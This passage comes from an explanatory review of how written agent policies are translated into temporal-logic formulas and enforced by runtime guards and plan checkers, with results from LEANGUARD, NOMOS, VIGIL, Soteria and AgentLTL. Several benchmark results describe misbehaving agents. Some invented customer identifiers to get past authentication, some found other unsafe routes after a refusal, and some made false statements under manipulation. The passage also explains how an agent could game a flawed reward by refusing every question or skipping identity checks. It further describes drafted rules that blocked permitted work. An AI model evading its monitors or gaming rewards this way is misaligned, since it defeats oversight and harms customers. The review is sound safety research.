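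After a tutorial with practice questions, each person judged 30 cases and got 45% right on average. Half the formulas were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid". They were usually right about valid formulas and usually wrong about formulas that allowed a loss, which correspond to rules that are too weak.

Participants saw some cases as raw formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle. The 13 people who knew formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) tended to score somewhat higher, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

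*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do better if they work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten formulas, this time only as "valid" or "invalid". Some participants had to draw runs on the game map before answering. They needed three winning runs that obeyed the formula to answer "valid", or one losing run to answer "invalid". For some of them, software also checked that each run obeyed the formula.

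| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| judged the formula only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| drew runs | 66% | 36 minutes |
| drew runs that software checked | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy and confidence were not statistically significant. Without the software check, 34% of the runs that people drew broke the formula they were supposed to obey. Even correct runs could mislead, because a few good runs don't rule out bad ones. When a formula allowed a loss, people who wrongly called it valid were more likely to have drawn runs that obeyed it. One participant took a more useful approach and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could show reviewers such edge cases automatically.

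These percentages don't apply directly to a bank, because many participants were new to the logic, they had a single session, and the formulas in the second study contained 43 to 97 symbols. The bias towards answering "valid" may still apply. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers from *Little Tricky Logic*, the study of people's mistakes with LTL, and found signs of the same bias among students and researchers who already knew the logic.

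Newer work on model-written specifications provides less evidence about whether people notice errors. In *SpecSyn*, a 2026 paper on generating program specifications, 17 graduate students rated model-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones, but their ratings don't show whether they would have spotted a missing condition.

### Setting the clause beside the formula

Reading the formula can still help if the reviewer goes through the rule phrase by phrase and marks where each phrase appears in the formula. This is a good way to find omissions, which are common. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) classifies the errors in a set of model-written formulas, some of which had more than one error. The most common error was leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases), followed by defining propositions badly (29).

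Checking a formula phrase by phrase works less well when every phrase has a counterpart but one of the counterparts is wrong. In `¬transfer U verified`, `U` matches the word "until", so a reviewer who ticks off phrases may not notice that the formula requires verification to happen eventually.

### Asking the rule's owner about runs

The owner of a rule can label short runs as allowed or forbidden without reading any logic, and software can then check the formula against those labels. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) favours agreeing on both kinds of example with experts in the field before anyone writes the specification. The draft specification then can't influence which examples people think of. However, the labels test the formula only on the listed runs. Saha and colleagues, who had people judge one violating run per formula, likewise warn that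 agreement on that run does not show that the formula handles other runs correctly.

To choose between two candidate formulas, the most useful run to ask about is a distinguishing trace, which satisfies one but not the other. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, build a whole formula from such questions. Their program lists formulas up to a certain size, picks two that fit the answers so far, finds a distinguishing trace and asks for its label. It then discards every formula that the label contradicts.

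In their example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up the next. At one point the program is considering these two formulas:

- `G(pickup → F X deliver)`
- `G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver))`

It shows the user the run "pickup, pickup, deliver" to accept or reject. The first formula accepts this run because a delivery follows both pickups. The second rejects it because the robot picks up another object before delivering the first. The user rejects the run, which rules out the first formula.

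When the program compared every remaining candidate, it identified all 36 target formulas in the tests. It asked fewer than seven questions on average, in addition to using ten initial runs. But the tests used a simulated user that always gave the right label. If a person mislabelled one run, the program would discard the correct formula, so a bank should ask about important runs more than once.

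### Testing the examples with altered formulas

A set of labelled runs may be so easy that a wrong formula passes it. A reviewer can check this by making small deliberate changes to the formula and seeing whether the changed versions give a wrong answer on any run. Suppose the bank has only two labelled runs for its transfer rule, "verify, transfer" (allowed) and "transfer" (forbidden). Each altered formula below gives the right answer on both, so the bank needs the extra run beside it to detect the change.

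| Altered formula | Extra run that exposes it | Owner's label |
|---|---|---|
| `transfer → O verified` | look up balance, transfer | forbidden |
| `G(transfer → Y verified)` | verify, look up balance, transfer | allowed |
| `¬transfer U verified` | look up balance | allowed |

Some changes to a formula don't alter its meaning, so no run will satisfy one version and violate the other. A solver should therefore first check that the two versions are not equivalent.

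Altered formulas can also test the reviewer. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) tested three small language models as reviewers, using formulas in first-order logic without temporal operators. On long sentences designed to be difficult, the best model accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the altered ones. On shorter sentences from an older benchmark, it rejected 97.8% of the altered formulas. A bank could slip a few altered formulas into a human reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer marks as correct.

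### Translating the formula back into English

*Back-translation* turns a draft formula into English so that the rule's owner can compare it with the intended rule. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) describes a system that does this after every draft. In one example, the user wants a projector blind to stay closed for the next five minutes. The first draft uses "eventually", and the system translates it as saying that the blind is closed "at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user objects, and the next draft uses "always".

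Real users tried the system on 40 requirements with seven language models. In 202 of the 280 sessions, the user accepted a formula within ten rounds. With the four strongest models, users did so in 154 of 160 sessions. Acceptance shows that the user was satisfied with the English description, which is weaker evidence than a check of the formula itself. In separate automated runs, language models decided whether to accept each description, and experts then examined 634 accepted formulas and found five that were wrong.

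Back-translation fails when the English repairs the formula. Take `F verified → (¬transfer U verified)`, the faulty transfer formula that passes the automatic checks. Here are two possible paraphrases:

- "No transfer happens before identity is verified."
- "If identity is verified at some point, no transfer happens before then. If identity is never verified, transfers are unrestricted."

The first paraphrase restores the bank's rule and hides the fault, while the second describes the formula. A language model that has seen the original clause is likely to produce something like the first, because it can infer what the formula was meant to express. Ye and Yin therefore show their back-translator only the formula and instruct it not to repair anything. Names like `verified` and `transfer` still hint at the intended rule, so a cautious reviewer could replace them with neutral letters before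 asking for a paraphrase.

An accurate paraphrase can still be ambiguous. "No transfer until identity is verified" is a natural reading of `¬transfer U verified` and matches the bank's rule word for word, but the owner can't tell from it that the formula requires verification to happen eventually. The paraphrase should state what happens if the awaited event never comes. In a test of Ye and Yin's automatic judges on 400 cases, the only wrong formula they accepted involved an unclear grouping of "and" and "or".

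Some systems also translate the English paraphrase back into a second formula and compare it with the first. If the first formula is wrong and the paraphrase describes it accurately, the second formula repeats the error and the two agree. In Clark and Katz's tests, a check of this kind rejected only 22% of altered formulas on one benchmark and 16% on another. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) treats such agreement as necessary but not sufficient.

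Comparing the words of the two English sentences is no more reliable. "No transfer until verification" and "no verification until transfer" contain the same words but require opposite orders, so a score based only on word frequencies cannot distinguish them. *VeriTrans* (2026) uses a similarity score based on word frequencies, and acknowledges that this does not test whether the sentence and the formula mean the same thing.

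Careless acceptance does more damage when drafts go through many rounds. Ye and Yin gave their automatic judge a 10% chance of accepting each wrong formula. With one of the weaker models, the share of requirements that ended in a correct formula fell from 76% to 62.5%, although the judge accepted a formula for 92% of them. If ten drafts in a row are wrong, a judge with that error rate has a 65% chance of accepting one of them. An owner who has rejected several drafts should therefore read the next one more carefully, though the temptation is to read it less carefully.

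### A second translation

A second person can translate the clause without seeing the first formula, and a solver can then compare the two. If they differ, the solver can produce a run that satisfies only one of them, and the rule's owner decides whether the rule allows that run. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) uses the same idea with a language model, which writes each specification in two formal languages. The system accepts a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent, on the reasoning that the model is less likely to make the same mistake in both languages. Two people could similarly write the transfer rule, one using a weak until and the other using past-time operators. They may still agree on the wrong meaning if the clause misleads both.

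Experts can find mistakes in finished requirements by reviewing one another's work. The experts who wrote Ye and Yin's requirements raised 123 substantive objections this way, then revised 120 entries and dropped three. The revised entries made up about 3% of the final 3,556 requirements.

### A trial in log-only mode

A trial in log-only mode is best at finding rules that are too strong, because the log records legitimate calls that the policy would have refused. Such a trial can easily miss a rule that is too weak. If the situation that would expose the weakness arises in one conversation in a thousand, a trial of 500 conversations has a 61% chance of missing it.

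A log with no violations can also mean that the rule never applied. AWS records whether its engine evaluated temporal conditions for a request, but not whether any condition matched. The trial also cannot show how the agent would react to a refusal, for example whether it would try another tool. Under enforcement, a refused call leaves an error event in the session's history. In log-only mode, the call goes ahead and presumably leaves a response event, so later decisions may differ from those under enforcement.

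### Reviewing the incident-ticket rule

Nikolaou and colleagues open their paper on CaMeLoT, the plan checker, with a policy for an agent that handles security alerts. The policy begins, "An incident ticket must exist for all steps". It adds that the ticket "must be resolved or escalated to the incident response team before you finish". To illustrate what their system could extract, they give a formula that amounts to:

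`G(open → F closed)`

The formula requires only that an open ticket eventually be closed. If `open` and `closed` refer to the ticket's status, comparing the clause with the formula reveals four phrases that the formula drops or changes. For each phrase, there is a run that one allows and the other forbids.

| Phrase | Run | Policy | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| "must exist" | read alert, isolate computer, finish | forbids | accepts |
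| "for all steps" | isolate computer, create ticket, resolve it, finish | forbids | accepts |
| "resolved or escalated" | create ticket, isolate computer, close ticket as a duplicate, finish | forbids | accepts |
| "resolved or escalated" | create ticket, escalate it (leaving it open), finish | allows | rejects |
| "before you finish" | create ticket, isolate computer, finish; a colleague resolves the ticket next day | forbids | accepts |

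The last run matters only if the trace continues after the agent finishes. If the trace stops there, "eventually" already means "before the end".

"For all steps" needs a decision from the policy's owner. In Nikolaou and colleagues' safe plan, the agent makes four tool calls to investigate the alert before it creates a ticket. Taken literally, the policy forbids this plan. It even forbids creating the ticket, since that is a step too. The reviewer can ask the owner about the run "read alert, create ticket, isolate computer, resolve ticket, finish". Suppose the owner allows it, because investigation may come first as long as the agent changes nothing. The corrected formula is then:

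`G(action → O created) ∧ G(done → O(resolved ∨ escalated))`

Here `action` is true when the agent calls any tool that changes something, except the one that creates the ticket. `created`, `resolved` and `escalated` are true when the corresponding tool succeeds, and `done` is true when the agent finishes. Both halves are safety rules, so a monitor can block an isolation without a ticket and stop the agent from finishing too early. An agent that crashes never reaches `done`, so a separate rule has to require the agent to finish.

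The rules that Nikolaou and colleagues tested capture part of the policy. S4 requires the agent to resolve or escalate any ticket it creates, and S6 requires a ticket before the agent isolates a computer, escalates or requests approval. S6 leaves out blocking an address and disabling an account, but S2 covers them indirectly because it requires an approval request before either action, and S6 requires a ticket before that request.

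The reviewer now has six runs, and the corrected formula gives the same verdict as the owner on all of them. However, these runs would not reveal a missing first G. Without it, the formula applies the ticket requirement only at position 0, but it still gives the same six verdicts because the run with the late ticket happens to start with the isolation. If the reviewer adds "read alert" to the front of that run, the two formulas give different verdicts.

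The finished record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clause | "An incident ticket must exist for all steps"; it "must be resolved or escalated to the incident response team before you finish" |
| Formula | `G(action → O created) ∧ G(done → O(resolved ∨ escalated))` |
| Choices | Investigation may come before the ticket. Even a false alarm needs a ticket. Closing a ticket as a duplicate does not resolve it. Each run has one ticket, which nobody reopens. A separate rule requires the agent to finish. |
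| Accepted runs | read alert, create ticket, isolate, resolve, finish |
| | create ticket, escalate, finish |
| Rejected runs | read alert, finish |
| | read alert, isolate, finish |
| | read alert, isolate, create ticket, resolve, finish |
| | create ticket, isolate, close as duplicate, finish |
| | create ticket, isolate, finish, colleague resolves next day |
| Reviewers | the head of security operations, who labelled the runs; an engineer who did not write the formula, who checked it against the clause |

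## What happens when agents are checked against translated rules?

Once a bank has reviewed its formulas, it can put them in a monitor that blocks any call they forbid. If the monitor works, compliance with the formulas will be 100%. Compliance with the written policy, which is what the bank cares about, can still be lower if a formula misstates a rule or a rule has no formula.

In an early experiment, Yang, Raman and colleagues (*Plug in the Safety Chip*, 2024) used GPT-4 to translate safety rules for a simulated household robot into LTL. A monitor blocked any action that would violate a formula and sent the reason to the robot's language model.

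| Set-up | Room navigation: safe runs | Room navigation: tasks completed | Household tasks: safe runs | Household tasks: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no rules | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
| rules in the prompt | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| monitor with GPT-4's formulas | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| monitor with expert-checked formulas | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

The monitor enforced whatever formulas it was given, so the unsafe runs in the third row suggest that some rules were mistranslated. Yang and colleagues also attribute that row's lower task completion rate to mistranslations.

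### No forbidden calls, but fewer completed tasks

*LEANGUARD*, published in November 2026, reports a larger test on τ²-Bench, the benchmark for customer-service agents. The researchers drafted 45 rules from the retail, airline and telecom policies with a model's help, then corrected them by hand. The rules are written in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and include past-time operators. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks under three conditions. "Feedback" means a refusal names the failed rule and adds a hint.

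| | No guard | Guard, bare refusal | Guard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| forbidden calls that took effect | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| – retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| – airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| – telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| runs flagged by a language-model judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The zeros in the first row result from the design. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* likewise reports that its guard raised compliance with the formulas from 38% to 100% for open-weight models and from 81% to 100% for closed ones.

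The 33 forbidden calls are a minimum, because the count comes from replaying recorded runs, and a replay can't show whether the customer had confirmed an action. In the guarded runs, the guard stopped 338 changes that the customer hadn't confirmed, so unguarded agents probably broke the rules far more than 33 times.

The overall drop in completed tasks was statistically significant with bare refusals but not with feedback. Almost all of the drop came from retail, where one rule is stricter than the written policy because it allows only one modification per order. A telecom rule about the customer's identity is also stricter than the policy. Together, these two rules stopped 164 calls, about a tenth of all the calls the guard stopped. A few of the 164 may have violated the written policy too, since a stricter rule also forbids whatever the policy forbids. The researchers left both rules out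 when they counted the unguarded agents' violations.

All 164 refusals were correct under the formulas, but some denied customers a change that the policy entitled them to, and the compliance figures don't show this. A bank would have the same problem if it meant one identity check to cover a whole conversation but enforced the fresh-check formula. Its monthly report would count every refused second transfer as a violation prevented. The one-modification rule may explain part of the loss in retail, but the researchers did not repeat the test without it.

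### A language model as judge of the written policy

To estimate compliance with the written policy, the researchers had Qwen3.8-27B read each run and flag executed calls that broke it. The guard had allowed every call that the judge flagged in the guarded runs, so each flag reveals either a gap in the rules, a fault in the recorded evidence or a mistake by the judge. With feedback, the judge flagged 97 calls in 88 runs:

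| Subject of the flag | Calls |
|---|---|
| consent, although the guard had a confirmation on record | 38 |
| facts that the judge could not see | 22 |
| matters for which there was no formula | 34 |
| calls that changed nothing | 3 |

The second row includes roaming services that the guard allowed because the customer's phone was abroad, information the judge lacked. The third includes handing customers over to a person too early. The first is harder to interpret because a separate model simulated the screen on which customers confirmed actions and sometimes recorded the wrong thing, such as an approval that omitted the customer's payment limit. The judge was also one of the five models under test, so it judged some of its own runs. The 6.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how often guarded agents broke the policy.

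### Scoring against separately written rules

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to draft the rules its guard enforces, but counts violations on the same benchmark using a separate set of hand-written rules. This can expose mistranslations. If a drafted rule is too weak and lets a violation through, the hand-written rules catch it.

In the airline tests, violations fell from 66.3% of the calls that changed something to 2.6% with the guard, and in retail they fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline agents also made 116 such calls with the guard, compared with 353 without it.

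The unguarded rates are much higher than *LEANGUARD*'s 33 calls in 1,390 runs would suggest. The two studies used different models and counted violations differently. Yu and colleagues include the clause that requires the customer's confirmation, which *LEANGUARD*'s replay could not check. The unguarded airline rate also depends on how that clause is read, falling from 66.3% to 36.8% if one confirmation can cover several changes. Nearly half of the reported airline violations therefore depend on whether one check covers one action or many, the same question raised by the bank's transfer rule.

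Drafted rules can also stop an agent from working. The model translated the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools needed for authentication. Another draft required the customer's approval for eight tools that only read data, so the agent would have had to ask permission to check a flight's status.

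Yu and colleagues catch some of these faults by comparing each rule with the tool descriptions. They also replay the rules over recorded runs of the unguarded agent. In a domain they used for development, one rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls to its tool in runs where the agent completed its task. A bank could replay its rules over old logs in the same way before it blocks anything. High refusal rates show which rules to review first, though a rule with a high rate may still be right, since an agent can complete a task by breaking the policy.

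### VIGIL's verdicts on labelled runs

VIGIL's accuracy figures also measure how well its verdicts match the written policy. Li and colleagues tested it on 152 recorded runs of agents using *skills*, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that an agent loads for a task. The researchers compared each run with the skill's written rules and labelled 72 as violations and 80 as compliant. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the formulas, and software checked only that they were well formed and used names from the run. A mistranslation could therefore show up as a wrong verdict.

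| System | Violations caught (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reading the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| AgentSpec, checking one call at a time | 34 | 12 |
| Progent, checking one call at a time | 40 | 47 |

VIGIL thus caught 95.8% of the violations (its recall), and 89.6% of its alerts were correct (its precision).

The labels favour clear cases. Li and colleagues kept a violation only if they could identify both the broken rule and the events in the trace that broke it. When they sampled compliant runs, they discarded any with an ambiguous rule or too little evidence. Ambiguous rules and missing events are two of the main difficulties in translation, so VIGIL would probably do worse on runs that hadn't been filtered this way.

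Its precision would also fall if violations were rarer than in the test runs, nearly half of which contained one. If only 2% of a bank's conversations contained a violation, the same error rates would produce about 19 correct alerts and 98 false ones per 1,000 conversations.

Li and colleagues attribute the false alarms to drafted formulas that were too broad or had the wrong temporal form, and the misses to actions hidden inside scripts. They give one example of each cause but do not break down all 11 errors. A further test supports their explanation of the false alarms. When they removed the structured format in which the model drafts its rules, the model more often wrote a flat ban where the policy required events in a certain order. VIGIL then caught 65 violations instead of 69 and raised 10 false alarms instead of 8.

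In a second study, VIGIL checked 216 runs of skills that companies and open-source projects had published. It raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them. They do not report reviewing the runs without alerts, so the number of missed violations is unknown.

Some of the 34 were plain breaches, such as an agent overwriting a file despite instructions never to do so. Others broke rules that the skill's documents had left out. In one run, an agent tested software with a tool that detects memory errors but left a memory limit switched on, which can hide crashes. The skill's documents did not include the requirement to turn off the limit when using the tool, so the researchers derived a rule from the tool's documentation. Findings like this are useful, but they show a gap in the written policy rather than an agent disobeying it.

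### What agents do after a refusal

A guard can prevent every forbidden call and still leave the customer's request undone. *LEANGUARD* reports a second test on DTap, a benchmark of attempts to manipulate agents, using a guard that let agents read records but not change anything. With the guard, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

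Most of this loss occurred because the guard had not been given the necessary permissions. Of the 1,918 ordinary cases that agents solved only without the guard, 992 first went wrong when the guard refused to register a patient, and 810 when it refused some other unauthorised change. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely require changes, the success rate on those tasks stayed at 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The telecom result is better evidence of protection, because attacks are also likely to fail when a guard stops an agent from doing anything.

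Agents rarely succeeded in making a refused action permissible, even when this was possible. On τ²-Bench, they met the missing requirement and later carried out the action in 34 of 620 cases without feedback and 48 of 526 with it.

In a more extreme case, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports that a checker intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions by airline and retail agents, yet in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both correctly and without a violation. Dantas and colleagues attribute this to agents finding other unsafe routes, and some agents did invent customer identifiers to get past authentication. But the experiment's design also contributed, because if the checker rejected three attempts in a turn, the system carried out the last one anyway. The checker was also a language model that didn't use formulas, and the agents had only 9 and 20 billion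 parameters, so the figures don't transfer directly to a checker that always blocks the actions it rejects.

AgentLTL, by Elkoussy and Perez, shows that the response to a violation matters too. They tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure that use simple arithmetic tools. Each run received a score:

score = 1 − (weight of the broken rules ÷ weight of all the rules)

In one setting, the monitor blocked a forbidden call with a warning but allowed the call if the agent repeated it. Average scores rose for five of the seven models, in one case from 0.79 to 0.96, and fell slightly for the two that had scored highest without a monitor. In a stricter setting, the monitor ended the run after three violations of the same rule, which left the agent no chance to recover. Three of the seven models had their lowest scores in this setting.

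### Formulas as a training reward

Elkoussy and Perez also used the compliance score to train a model with 4 billion parameters. The score made up half of the reward, the correctness of the answer made up a quarter, and the run's similarity to a reference solution made up the other quarter.

| Test | Correct answers, before → after | Compliance score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| full benchmark | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.56 → 0.78 |
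| two kinds of procedure left out of training | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.63 → 0.80 |

The reward combined three measures, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the formulas. The study also didn't test translation, because a program generated the rules from correct runs. Elkoussy and Perez say they did not examine how errors in the rules affect training.

A wrong formula could do more harm as a reward than in a monitor. For example, the faulty transfer formula `F verified → (¬transfer U verified)` accepts any run in which the agent never verifies the customer. An agent trained on it would get the same compliance reward whether it carried out the identity check or skipped it. If the agent were also rewarded for completing the customer's request, skipping the check would be more rewarding, since the run is shorter and no customer ever fails the check. Training would then encourage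 unverified transfers, which a monitor using the same formula would only fail to catch. The strong-until version, `¬transfer U verified`, would instead teach the agent to verify even customers who only want to know the opening hours.

Rewarding an agent for satisfying a correct formula can encourage the wrong behaviour if the agent can satisfy it vacuously. One AgentLTL rule requires every name, file path and number in an answer to appear in some tool result. A refusal that mentions none of these satisfies the rule, so an agent rewarded for this rule alone could score perfectly by refusing every question. When Elkoussy and Perez told Gemma-4-31B to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, the share of answers that were both correct and supported rose from 0% to 3.4%. The share that were supported but incorrect rose from 1.6% to 9.7%, and most of the increase in supported answers consisted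 of refusals.

### What a guarantee covers

*LEANGUARD* includes a machine-checked proof that the guard allows a call only if the call and the recorded history satisfy the policy's formulas. The proof does not show that the formulas match the written policy. It holds for the two rules that are stricter than the policy, and it would still hold if the formulas omitted half the handbook.

The proof also assumes that the recorded events are correct and that other software accurately reports the order, account or booking from the company's systems. It does not cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent, which is where the payment limit was lost.

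Finally, the guarantee applies only to calls that pass through the guard. In the DTap test, 289 attacks succeeded despite the guard, though in each case the guard had allowed no call that changed anything. The harm came from what the agent said, such as a false statement about a bill or a request for card details on a pretext. Among customer-service and travel attacks that depended only on the agent's reply, the success rate fell only from 41.0% to 30.2%.

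A guard that only refuses calls also can't make an agent act. *LEANGUARD*'s temporal operators all refer to the past, so the guard could enforce the bank's transfer rule but could not ensure that the agent resolves or escalates a dispute.

### Checking the plan or watching the run

Checking a plan in advance can cover such duties. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a plan check with a runtime monitor. A language model writes a plan in a restricted programming language. A verifier then checks that each call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it satisfies the formulas. In one example, the plan looks up a booking and cancels it if it is less than 24 hours old. The verifier rejects this plan because the plan never checks whether the customer has already flown, and the model has to repair it. Unlike CaMeLoT's models, these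 plans keep conditions such as the 24-hour limit, so the verifier can exclude paths that could never occur.

He and colleagues still need the monitor because the agent may depart from its plan, and because the system goes ahead with a partly verified plan if repeated repairs fail. The two checks miss different problems:

| Problem | Plan check | Runtime monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The plan opens a dispute and never deals with it. | finds it before the agent starts | finds it when the run ends |
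| The agent departs from an approved plan and attempts a forbidden call. | misses it | blocks the call |
| A tool returns a result that its description rules out. | misses it | can stop the run if it checks results |
| A procedure reaches a forbidden step halfway through. | finds it before the agent starts | blocks the step, but earlier steps have already taken effect |
| A formula misstates its rule. | misses it | misses it |

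The case in the fourth row can be serious. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping a transaction midway may leave a system in an inconsistent state. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a monitor that looks ahead without a complete plan. It uses LTL formulas to work out which calls are unsafe and which help the agent meet duties it must fulfil before finishing. When it blocks a call, it suggests a prerequisite or corrected arguments.

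On 207 tasks with four models, He and colleagues report 100% compliance with their formulas, compared with at most 93% for other methods. Their agents also completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as the best alternative, partly, the researchers say, because the plan showed the agent another way forward after a refusal. A language model drafted the formulas, and the researchers then checked them against the policies clause by clause, correcting errors and adding what was missing.
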